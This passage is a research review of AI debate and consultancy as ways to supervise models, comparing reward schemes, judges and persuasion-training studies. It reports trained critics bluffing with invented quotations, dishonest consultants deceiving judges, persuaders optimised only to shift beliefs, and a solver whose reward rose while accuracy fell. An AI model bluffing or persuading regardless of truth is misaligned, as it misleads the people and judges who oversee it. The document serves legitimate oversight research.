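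The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer in debate training than in training without a critic. The judge did not improve, but it kept its ability to judge solutions by an increasingly capable model. The hidden-passage result is more favourable, perhaps because a better debater shows the judge evidence it could not otherwise see, whereas in the mathematics debates the judge can read the whole problem from the start.

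A stable judge was enough to train a better solver. The debater's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, while the judge model solved 66.7% of them on its own. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. These figures measure how often the debater's own solution is right, so they are not comparable with the judge's accuracy in the NYU study.

Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for judge accuracy, which the main experiments never do. They kept the model that wrote the solutions unchanged and used the answer key to reward the critic whenever the judge reached the correct verdict. To earn this reward, the critic had to support correct solutions and attack wrong ones, and its reward rose only slowly.

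When the researchers trained the same kind of model to classify the solutions itself, it learned reasonably well, so the critic's own ability does not seem to have been the obstacle. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdicts. Either problem would also limit training on judge confidence, because a debater can learn to present good evidence only if the judge responds to it.

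### Did it help to score each speech separately?

The NYU debater learned from scores for individual speeches, and the judge became more accurate, but the study does not show that those scores caused the improvement. Arnesen and colleagues compared their reward formulas only by win rate. Even the model with binary labels learned from pairs from the same branching rollouts. They did not train a debater whose speeches were both scored with the judge's final confidence.

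The one-speech experiment suggests that scoring each speech separately is not essential. The judge was just as accurate and the trend was still positive when each side gave only one speech, which left no credit to divide. If the second speech hardly affects the verdict, dividing credit between two speeches would make little difference.

The rollout design also limits how much the scoring could have mattered. A closing speech's score is already the judge's final confidence in its debate, so averaging over several endings changes only the scores of opening speeches, which make up a third of the pairs.

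The averaging could matter for those openings. Suppose debates with one opening end at confidences of 0.8 and 0.4, and debates with another end at 0.5 both times. The first opening is better because its average is 0.6 rather than 0.5. If the researchers finished only one debate from each opening, they would prefer the wrong opening half the time. Such errors would slow learning, but enough examples could make up for them.

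A direct test would train two-speech debaters on the same transcripts with different scores. One debater would learn from the judge's final confidence averaged over several endings, and the other from a single final confidence. Researchers would then compare judge accuracy as well as win rate. The hidden-passage task suits this test poorly as long as second speeches add so little. The weakened judge of Kenton and colleagues would suit it better, because a later speech did make a difference in that experiment.

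## What happens when confidence is read after every turn?

No known study has trained two opposing debaters with rewards based on the judge's confidence after each speech. The closest tests come from persuasion training, where one model learns to persuade another. The listener replies and raises objections, but it doesn't defend a rival answer and isn't trained to win. In two such studies, rewarding the persuader for every turn made it more effective, but neither study could test whether such rewards would make a judge more accurate.

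One experiment with opposed players produced a probability at every step. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover to break a claim about a QuALITY story into smaller claims, and an estimator to give each of these a probability of being true. But both players' rewards depended on truth labels from a stronger model, so neither earned anything for shifting a judge's confidence. The players, which had only a billion parameters, learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or stopped conveying useful information. Kenton and colleagues also come close by comparing several versions of one randomly chosen speech, but their judge votes only after each debate has finished.

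### ToMAP: a separate reward for each argument

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained a persuader on contested claims from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The listener's instructions tell it to start out opposed, and each side speaks three times. After every reply, the researchers ask the listener how far it agrees with the claim, from 0 to 4, and then how far it agrees with the opposite claim. They ask both questions because language models sometimes agree with a statement and its opposite. The two answers give an agreement score between 0 and 1:

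S = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

The reward for an argument is the change in S divided by the largest change possible in that direction. A rise is divided by 1 − S and a fall by S, with S taken before the argument.

| S before | S after | Change | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +1.00 |
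| 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

Han and colleagues scale the reward because they expect a listener who already mostly agrees to be harder to persuade further. But the scaling also rewards raising the listener's confidence and then letting it fall back. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.75 gives a reward of 0.50, while the fall back to 0.50 gives a penalty of only 0.33, leaving a net reward of 0.17. With plain differences in confidence, the two changes would cancel out. This does no direct harm in ToMAP, where each argument receives only its own reward, but a debate reward that counts later gains should use the plain difference.

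The researchers train the persuader turn by turn because they found it difficult to optimise over whole conversations. Each turn is a separate task in which the persuader learns to write the argument that will shift the listener most, given the conversation so far. The researchers expected this to make training more stable and efficient. Their main experiments don't include a persuader trained on whole conversations, so they don't show what the method loses by ignoring later turns.

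The persuaders were two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and the listener in training was Qwen2.5-7B. In the full method, the persuader also lists likely objections to its claim, then receives a small classifier's estimate of how strongly the listener holds each one. The table shows how many percentage points the listener's agreement rose over a conversation, averaged over three sets of topics. The last two listeners in the table were not used in training.

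| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, per-turn reward | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, per-turn reward and aids | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, per-turn reward | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, per-turn reward and aids | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

Across all three listeners, the two persuaders trained with the full method averaged 17.5 and 24.4 points. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which were not trained for the task, averaged 12.5 and 17.0. Imitating successful conversations helped much less than the per-turn reward, producing averages of 12.5 and 12.7.

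The per-turn reward worked well with the listener that supplied it, but the gains did not always transfer to other listeners. Without the aids, the trained Qwen persuader was less effective against Phi-4 than the untrained one, apparently because it had learned some habits that worked on its own listener but made it less convincing to Phi-4. A debater trained against a single judge runs the same risk.

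Its advantage also faded when Han and colleagues extended the conversations from three turns to ten. The Qwen persuader without the aids stopped making progress after the early turns and then lost ground. By the tenth turn it was only about 1 point ahead of the untrained model, while the full method was almost 12 points ahead. Repetition may explain more of this fading than the reward's omission of later turns, because the full method used the same reward and kept improving, while the persuader without the aids increasingly reused its own wording as training went on.

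The trained Qwen persuader with the aids conceded points and answered objections in advance more often than the untrained model, even though a reward for a speech's own gain should discourage concessions. This may be partly because Han and colleagues measure agreement after the listener has replied, so a concession has a whole exchange in which to raise agreement.

### PROBE-RPO: gains anchored to an outcome

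Liu and colleagues measure the listener's belief in finer detail and also reward how the conversation ends. Their method, PROBE-RPO, uses invented scenarios in which the persuader makes a practical request. In one, a hospital's chief medical officer asks a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped pioneer. The listener has a hidden profile that explains its resistance. The listener can accept the request, accept on one condition, reject it or leave the matter open.

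After each reply, the researchers copy the listener's view of the conversation and put three yes-or-no questions to the copy. Does the persuader understand what worries me? Is the persuader persuasive? Am I more open to the proposal than before? For each question, they subtract the model's probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes". The average of the three is the belief B_t, which runs from −1 to 1. They then delete the copy, so the questions cannot affect the conversation. The reward for the turn is

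r_t = (B_t − B_(t−1)) / 2

As with confidence gains in debate, the changes add up to a total that depends only on the first and last values, here (B_T − B_0)/2. The persuader therefore gets no reward for how receptive the listener was at the start.

In one test conversation, a laboratory manager asks a senior scientist to repeat an experiment before publishing it. The five turns earned rewards of 0.00, 0.01, 0.72, 0.24 and 0.03. The third turn, which offered a concrete 30-day plan, earned most of the reward. The first turn asked about the reason for the scientist's concern and earned nothing, although the answer may have made the later offer possible. PROBE-RPO can still reward that question, because during training it also credits each turn with the gains that follow.

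Rewarding belief gains alone gives the persuader no incentive to ask for a decision. Liu and colleagues therefore add a terminal reward of +3 for acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A separate model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the quality of the strategy. The persuader is Qwen3-4B and the listener is Qwen3-14B. The table shows how 120 new scenarios ended when the researchers removed parts of the reward.

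| Training reward | Accepted | Accepted on a condition | Undecided | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Decision only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Decision and strategy score | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Belief gains only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| All three | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

Adding the per-turn reward to the full terminal reward raised acceptances from 43 to 63 out of 120 scenarios. A difference of that size is unlikely to come from the choice of scenarios, but the researchers trained only one model with each reward, so random variation in training could account for part of it. They also used these 120 scenarios to pick the best saved version of each model.

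The weight of the per-turn reward strongly affected how often the persuader won full acceptance. When the researchers doubled it, the best version won full acceptance in only 30.0% of scenarios, although it moved the listener's belief just as far. Belief rose almost as much before a conditional acceptance as before a full one, so rewarding those gains gave the persuader little reason to settle the last condition. The doubled weight had looked best on the training conversations.

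In an analysis of 5,108 of the persuaders' messages, those that spelled out who would do what, and by when, had the strongest positive association with acceptance but the most negative one with belief gains. Open questions about the listener's concerns had the strongest positive association with belief gains and no significant one with acceptance. Across thirteen kinds of message, the ranking by association with acceptance was unrelated to the ranking by association with belief gains.

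### What would carry over to debate?

The clearest benefit in PROBE-RPO was a denser reward signal. The training algorithm runs four conversations from the same scenario and learns from the differences in their rewards. With the terminal reward alone, all four conversations received the same score in 21% of cases, so the model learned nothing from those cases. Adding the belief gains broke most of these ties.

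Reading confidence after every turn would help a debater trained on verdicts. It would help much less if the reward were already the judge's final confidence, because four debates rarely end at exactly the same probability. Liu and colleagues did not train a persuader on the total change in belief, given as a single reward at the end, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reading belief at all and how much from reading it after every turn.

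A speech's own gain should also be less noisy than the final confidence. Suppose each speech in a four-speech debate moves the judge's confidence by 10 points in a random direction, on top of its real effect. The three speeches after the opening then add about 17 points of noise to the final confidence, but none to the opening's own gain. ToMAP has this advantage. PROBE-RPO loses most of it because it also counts later gains, so it removes only the noise from earlier turns.

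Whether the right turn gets the credit depends on the quality of the confidence readings. In PROBE-RPO, 83% of the individual readings were within 0.05 of a definite yes or no, so one or two turns could collect nearly all the reward. The untuned GPT-4-Turbo judge also tended to give extreme readings. A debate judge would need to be calibrated throughout the debate before gains in its confidence could be used to identify which speech was responsible for the result.

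The main results of both studies do not transfer to debate training, because the goal of persuasion is to change what the listener believes. The ToMAP claims are matters of opinion and the PROBE-RPO scenarios are requests, so neither has a correct answer for the listener to find. Neither reward depends on whether the persuader's facts are true. In debate terms, both studies measure something like win rate.

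The persuader also faces nobody who knows it is bluffing. A listener can doubt an invented figure, but it has no hidden story from which to quote the real one. These experiments therefore cannot show how often, in debate, rewarding each speech for its own gain in judge confidence would reward a bluff that the opponent later exposes.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train copies of the same debater against the same fixed judge and change only the score each speech receives. Three possible scores are the final confidence, the rollout-estimated confidence that Arnesen and colleagues use, and the gain in confidence from the speech itself. ToMAP suggests a fourth, the change in confidence from just before a speech to just after the opponent's next reply. If a bluff raises confidence from 0.5 to 0.8 and the reply lowers it to 0.3, the fourth score would be −0.2, instead of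 the +0.3 the bluff would get for its own gain.

The four scores need very different amounts of text. The table shows how many speeches a model must write to compare two openings in a debate where the sides take turns and speak twice each.

| Score | Speeches written |
|---|---|
| Own gain | 2 |
| Gain after the reply | 4 |
| Final confidence | 8 |
| Rollout estimate with two endings per opening | 14 |

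Every version of the training should therefore get the same amount of compute, including compute for the judge's reading, rather than the same number of comparisons. Versions whose scores take less compute could then train on more data, which could make up for some of the errors in those scores. A second test with equal numbers of examples would show which score is more informative per speech.

The mathematics problems and weakened judge that Kenton and colleagues used would suit this test, because replies mattered there and the critics often bluffed by inventing quotations and claiming that the first debater had misread the question. Giving one side a correct solution and the other a tempting wrong one would keep judge accuracy comparable, since accuracy would no longer depend on how many problems the debaters can solve. All versions would also need the same word limit, because in preliminary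 runs without one, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length.

The main result would be the judge's accuracy on new problems when each trained debater argues against a copy of itself. Win rates between the four debaters would show which had become most persuasive. The researchers should also record the judge's confidence after every speech in all four versions, even where it isn't used as a reward, and compare it with the average confidence at the end.

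The test would have to be larger than most of those so far. If judge accuracy is near 77% and the questions are independent, the difference between two debaters has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points on 433 questions and about 2 points on 1,000. Using the same questions for every debater would reduce the error somewhat, but the test would still need several training runs per score to separate the effect of the reward from luck.

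If rewarding a speech for its own gain in judge confidence teaches debaters to bluff, their speeches should raise confidence sharply and lose more of that gain after the reply than the other debaters' speeches do. The judge should also be less accurate than with rollout estimates. If accuracy is the same and confidence holds up after replies, the judge can already detect most bluffs, and researchers could save compute by not finishing each debate.

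## Does the same reward help when there is no opponent?

In the NYU study, rewarding a consultant that had no opponent with the judge's final confidence made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues trained the consultant from the same base model as their debaters, with the same judge and the same kind of reward. The judge accepted the consultant's answer 36% of the time before this training and about half the time afterwards. Judge accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but it was no higher with the final consultant than with the first.

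The opponent therefore seems to matter. How much it matters depends on what researchers ask the consultant to do and on how much of the other side's case the judge sees.

### Why the adviser is wrong half the time

When people cannot tell a true answer from a false one, ordinary training on their ratings rewards answers that merely sound true. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of this problem.

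Consultancy is harsher than ordinary training in two ways. A consultant with the wrong answer tries to mislead the judge, whereas a model trained on ratings may only come to do so unintentionally. The consultant is also wrong half the time, which is probably more often than a good model would be. Michael and colleagues chose the even split to match debate, where each answer is equally likely to be correct before anyone speaks.

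### People advising people

Michael and colleagues used people as debaters, consultants and judges, because they wanted more skilled arguers than the models of 2023. The 19 participants included 12 students from New York University's debate team. They worked on the hidden-passage task, in sessions that ran as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers and gives a starting probability, which is nearly always close to 50%.
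2. In a debate, both debaters write an opening of up to 750 characters, a third of which can be quotation. A consultant gets twice as much space, so the judge can receive the same amount of text per round.
3. The judge gives a new probability, asks questions if necessary, and decides whether to stop.
4. If the judge continues, the debaters take turns to reply, or the consultant replies alone.

The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. The debaters' scoring rule was a human version of the log-probability reward that Arnesen and colleagues later tried. The debaters could see the judge's confidence after every round, but only the final value affected their scores.

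| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Calibration error of the final confidence | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Information gained per round | 0.09 bits | 0.01 bits |

The difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the p-value stayed just below 0.05 after adjusting for differences between judges. The researchers also added consultancy partway through the project, after some of the participants had changed. The result would be weak evidence by itself, but later studies found gaps of a similar size.

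Consultants with the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If right and wrong consultants were equally common, judges must have been correct about 88% of the time when the consultant was right. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge was mistaken, the judge failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant. Judges could ask for passages that supported the other answer, but the consultant could reply that there were none. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to quote those passages.

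Consultancy also distorted the judges' confidence. The researchers pooled the confidence readings from all rounds and compared them with how often the judges were right. Below 90% confidence, judges were underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in both.

These confident mistakes explain why judges gained so little information from consultancies, even though they ended up right 74% of the time. A judge who moves from 50% to 95% confidence in the correct answer gains 0.93 bits, but one who moves to 95% confidence in the wrong answer loses 3.3 bits, which cancels the gain from more than three successes. With the penalty for extra rounds included, judges in consultancies would on average have scored better by reporting 50% at the start and stopping there.

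To let a machine learn from the judge's confidence during a debate, Michael and colleagues also suggested training a model to predict the final outcome after every turn and using its predictions as a reward. They compared this to *market making*, a 2020 proposal by Evan Hubinger in which a single model is rewarded for how far each argument moves a judge's belief. That judge learns to predict what a person would believe after hearing every possible argument.

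### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in that study knew nothing about the stories, so they had no prior opinions to overcome. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. These people judged factual claims about the disease before and after an AI debate or consultancy, in 448 sessions of each kind.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The debate group finished 10 points ahead but had started about 2 points ahead, so debate's advantage was about 8 points. Consultancy also tended to raise people's confidence whether or not they were right.

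### What happens as consultants become more persuasive?

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* replaced the human experts with language models, and again gave a consultant twice as many words per speech as a debater. With GPT-4-Turbo and best-of-16 selection, human judges were right 78% of the time after a consultancy, 10 percentage points less than after a debate. The gap was significant whether the human judges asked the questions themselves or read a finished conversation in which GPT-4-Turbo had asked them.

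Model judges gained much less from a consultant than from a debate. GPT-4-Turbo was right 48% of the time with no help, 54% with a consultant and 76% after a debate. With only 47 questions, the 6-point gain from a consultant could easily be chance. Debate also beat consultancy on the larger set of 400 questions.

The researchers then made the consultants more persuasive with best-of-N selection and with critique-and-refinement. Judge accuracy fell, whereas it had risen in debate. Selection helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so consultants with the wrong answer had more room to improve.

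Taking the majority of several verdicts from the judge did not help in consultancies either. More votes slightly lowered accuracy, probably because the judge kept making the same mistakes, whereas a majority of three raised accuracy by 4 points in debates. Longer conversations did help, mainly because consultants arguing for the wrong answer became less convincing over more rounds of questions.

Arnesen and colleagues objected that this judge agreed too readily. It sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Half of the answers are wrong, so a judge that accepts 90% of all answers can be right at most 60% of the time.

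Part of the fall in accuracy therefore follows from how accuracy and win rate are measured. Once a consultant wins more than half the time, every further rise in its win rate lowers the highest accuracy the judge can reach. Debate has no such limit, because one side wins and the other loses however persuasive they both are. The fall is still a problem for anyone using such a judge, but it is weak evidence of how consultancy would work with a less gullible one.

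The NYU experiment provides that test, because its judge had been tuned to stop favouring consultants. A judge that accepts 36% of a consultant's answers can be right at most 86% of the time, and one that accepts half of them can be right every time. Accuracy therefore had plenty of room to improve with training, but it stayed at about 68%. Better consultants made no detectable difference to this judge's accuracy, whereas they reduced the accuracy of the agreeable judge.

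When Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants to give only one speech, accuracy rose with the consultants' skill, but the trend was too noisy to distinguish from chance (p > 0.15). This is weaker evidence against a benefit than a flat trend would be, because a small benefit from better consultants could have gone unnoticed.

### Does forcing the consultant to lie make the baseline too weak?

A real assistant usually chooses its own answer, so forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would reject could make consultancy look worse than any system that people would actually use. In the human study, judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest consultant and 60% with a dishonest one. If the consultant chose its own answer and was right on 80% of questions, the same judges would be right 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 82% of the time, close to the 84% for debate.

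This calculation assumes that the judges would not change their behaviour, and it leaves debate unchanged, although debaters could also choose their own answers.

The handicap can also work in consultancy's favor. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human experts with GPT-4 in the same sessions, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. Judges of consultancies did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), because its clumsy lies were easy to spot. Consultancy therefore looks better when the consultant who has to lie is bad at it than it would with a skilled liar.

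Elasky and colleagues removed the handicap with *open consultancy*, an idea they credit partly to Fabien Roger. A model solves a problem and argues for its own solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the debate version, a critic also states whether it agrees and why. The judge can see the whole problem in both versions. The test set had 976 programming problems and 120 coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

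The researchers used macro-F1 to avoid rewarding judges that approve everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. If 80% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves every solution scores 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only about 0.44.

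The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself, based on a review of the transcripts.

| Task | Debater and judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points | Judge checked the answer: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
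| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate therefore beat consultancy in three of the five pairings, even though no consultant had to defend an answer it rejected. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant. Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often the judge approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 points. Approving a wrong solution is the more harmful mistake in training because it rewards the model for bad work.

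Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the last two pairings, debate had almost no advantage over a judge that saw the solution alone, and the judges in those pairings did less of their own checking after a critic had spoken. All the models, including those in the last two pairings, were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this more obvious condition does not predict when debate will help.

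Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successes involved the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues also did not train any of the models to win. Where debate helped, the judges were about as accurate as the critic, so they were mostly adopting its opinion. This works when the critic gives its honest view. A critic trained to lower the judge's confidence might attack correct solutions too, and these experiments do not show whether the judge would still benefit.

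### Separating the parts of debate

Debate differs from consultancy in several ways at once. The judge hears both sides, can compare them directly, and reads speeches by a model that trained against an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues separated these differences with three kinds of consultancy:

- In *single consultancy*, the judge reads two speeches by one consultant and decides whether its answer is correct.
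- In *ensembled consultancy*, the consultant argues for each answer in a separate session. The judge gives a confidence after each session, and the researchers combine the two.
- In *double consultancy*, the judge reads the speeches for both answers together and makes one decision. Neither side has seen the other's speeches.

The same consultant writes the speeches in all three forms of consultancy, and it trains only for single consultancy. Ensembled consultancy adds the evidence for the other answer and cancels out a judge's general tendency to agree. If the judge assigns 80% to one answer when a consultant defends it and 70% to the other when a consultant defends that one, it has agreed with both speeches, but the combined result favours the first answer. Double consultancy adds a direct comparison. Debate adds training against an opponent and, in the second round, the chance to reply.

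The table shows judge accuracy, averaged over versions of the models from different points in training. As before, easy questions are those where the imitation model would have defended the correct answer.

| Format | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
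| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate leads single consultancy by 9 points. About 4 of those points come from the judge hearing the evidence for both answers, 3 from comparing it directly, and 2 from the opponent. A researcher could therefore get most of the benefit without a debate by asking one model to argue for each answer and showing the judge both cases.

The first step also doubles the amount of text, but length probably does not explain the gain. The judge was about as accurate when consultants gave two speeches for the same answer as when they gave one, but a speech for the other answer helped.

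Adding a second consultant works only if it has to defend the other answer. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two consultants on the programming problems, each free to choose its own solution, and report that this did not close the gap with debate. Two such consultants may both be wrong, and neither has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

### Does training against an opponent matter?

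The last 2 points in the NYU comparison could come from the training or from the replies. A one-speech format separates the two because it has no replies. In both debate and double consultancy, the judge reads one speech for each answer, so the formats are identical at test time and only the training differs. Both debaters and consultants are rewarded during training with the judge's confidence in their speech, but the judge reads a debater's speech beside an opposing one and a consultant's speech alone.

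The invented numbers below show how this could change what a model learns.

| Speech | Judge's confidence when it reads the speech alone | Beside a well-supported opposing speech |
|---|---|---|
| Bold claims, no quotations | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Modest claims, good quotation | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Finding the quotation raises the consultant's reward by only 0.02, compared with 0.20 for the debater. The settings that Arnesen and colleagues used would train the consultant toward a 55% preference for the better speech and the debater toward an 80% preference.

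In the one-speech test, the judge was at first equally accurate with the debater and the consultant. From halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant. The difference was statistically significant for every version of the consultant except the last. Training against an opponent therefore made the speeches more useful to the judge, even though the debaters never answered each other. However, the consultant may have been catching up by the end.

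By contrast, the NYU group had found no significant difference between debate and double consultancy in its preliminary experiments (p = 0.38), where each side also gave one speech. But only one of the four models behind those debaters had trained on the judge's preferences. If the benefit comes from training against an opponent, a comparison with so little of that training probably wouldn't show it.

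The 2-point average in the main study probably understates what the opponent adds by the end of training, because it includes early versions of the debater that had trained against an opponent only briefly. Accuracy rose by 4 points over the debater's training but showed no clear trend for double consultancy. If debate and double consultancy started at the same accuracy, as they did in the one-speech test, the final gap would be about 4 points.

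The opponent also mattered more on hard questions. Debate beat double consultancy by 0.3 points on the easy questions and by 3.7 on the hard ones, where this was the largest of the three steps. With only about 150 hard questions, 3.7 points is five or six verdicts per version of the model. If the pattern holds on a larger set, showing the judge two separate cases would be enough for easy questions, and training against an opponent would be worthwhile mainly for questions that a model tends to get wrong by itself.

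## Do debaters become more truthful or only more convincing?

Training a model to win debates makes the judge more accurate only if it strengthens the model's case for correct answers more than its case for wrong ones. In the NYU experiments, debaters learned to quote more evidence, which helped the correct side slightly more than the wrong side. In mathematics experiments, where a debater can choose its own answer, the model that wrote the solutions became more accurate, but the critics of those solutions often learned to mislead the judge.

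### When does a more persuasive debater help?

Suppose a debater has an Elo rating of 100 when it defends correct answers and −100 when it defends wrong ones. The table shows three ways training could raise its average rating by 100 points. The win rate is the trained version's rate against the untrained version, averaged over debates where the trained version defends the correct answer and debates where it defends the wrong one. Judge accuracy is for debates between two copies of the same version.

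| What training improves | Rating with correct answers | Rating with wrong answers | Win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 100 | −100 | 50% | 76% |
| Both sides equally | 200 | 0 | 60% | 76% |
| Mostly the correct side | 250 | −50 | 59% | 85% |
| Mostly the wrong side | 150 | 50 | 62% | 64% |

The three trained debaters win almost equally often, so their win rates don't show whether they help the judge. The one that mainly improved at defending wrong answers wins slightly more often than the others, because it had more room to improve in the debates it used to lose.

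Whether debaters become more truthful or only more convincing depends on which skills they learn. Citing better evidence should mostly help the correct side, while distracting the judge from a passage that hurts the debater's case mostly helps the wrong one.

In Anthropic's 2023 results, training seems to have improved the debater about equally whether it was honest, meaning that it defended the correct answer, or dishonest. The researchers rated the two roles separately, and the dishonest debater also became more persuasive. The accuracy of any one version of the judge hardly changed as the debater's overall rating rose, so the honest and dishonest ratings probably rose by similar amounts. One researcher read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the debater had written them, and thought training had taught it to find the best evidence for whichever answer it was defending.

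The correct side's advantage may also depend on what the debater believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they agreed with, and presents this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. However, arguing against their beliefs could lead models to write more elaborate and better arguments, so the better argument was not always more persuasive.

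An advantage for sincere arguments helps the judge only when the debater's beliefs are true. In the NYU study, this advantage would have hurt the correct side on the hard questions, where the imitation model preferred the wrong answer, although the judge was still right on most of them.

### What did the NYU debaters learn?

Arnesen and colleagues found that the final debater's speeches quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitation model's did. The reward did not count quotations, so the debater must have learned to use them because they raised the judge's confidence.

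The consultant, by contrast, used 70% fewer quotations after training, although this trend was barely significant because the numbers varied so much. In the final consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in the first. The judge accepted the consultant's answers more often than before training, even though it was probably seeing less evidence for them.

Arnesen and colleagues tested whether the models had only learned to persuade the judge used in training. They had GPT-4o, which they had not tuned for judging, assess the same versions of each model. The win rates from the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Debaters that did well with one judge therefore also did well with the other, while much of what the consultants learned worked only on the judge used in training.

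A correlation does not show that the debaters improved equally with both judges. Because the versions came from the same training, steady improvement with both judges would be enough to produce a high correlation. GPT-4o may also have agreed too readily with consultants, as the untuned GPT-4-Turbo did, which would make its verdicts on them less informative.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that wrong answers optimised to convince one model also convinced models from other companies, so success with a second judge doesn't prove that a debater has become more truthful either. The increase in quotations is better evidence that the NYU debaters became more informative, because the experimenters checked the quotations against the story and the judge became 4 points more accurate.

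Anthropic's debaters quoted about the same amount throughout training, and better debaters did not make a given version of the judge more accurate. This fits the idea that the gain in the NYU study came from added evidence, though the two experiments differ in many other ways. Even in the NYU study, most of the improvement helped both sides.

### A solver that chooses its own answer

The hidden-passage experiments cannot show whether a debater becomes more truthful, because the experimenters choose the answer it defends. In the 2026 mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the first debater, or solver, chose its own answer, and an answer key showed whether it was right. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The model in training was in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge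 was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers kept fixed.

One model plays both the solver and the critic. In the two-turn format, training works as follows:

1. The researchers choose one turn at random, either the solution or the critique.
2. If they choose the critique, the model first writes a single solution, which all the critiques will share.
3. The model writes several versions of the chosen turn and finishes the debate once from each.
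4. The judge's eight votes on each finished debate decide how the solver and the critic share the reward.
5. The model learns only from the different versions of the chosen turn, and not from the text before it.

This resembles the branching rollouts of the NYU study, but each version gets only one ending. The eight votes average out the judge's inconsistency, but not chance differences in which critique a solution receives.

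The researchers compared debate with training in which the judge saw only the solution, and with training on verified answers.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | Judge's ability to tell right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 72.6% | Declined steadily |
| Debate | 74.7% | Stayed stable for much longer |
| Verified answers | 77.3% | No judge involved |

Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-percentage-point gap between training without a critic and training on verified answers, or about 45%. The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but the gain is less certain than that because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate result also pools four runs with different word limits or prompts, compared with three runs without a critic and one with verified answers.

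Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising, whereas with debate its accuracy levelled off near the peak. This difference matters more because nobody would know when to stop training on a task with no answer key, so a method that declines after its peak could easily leave the solver worse than it had been. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training examples taught the model to solve problems and partly because the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

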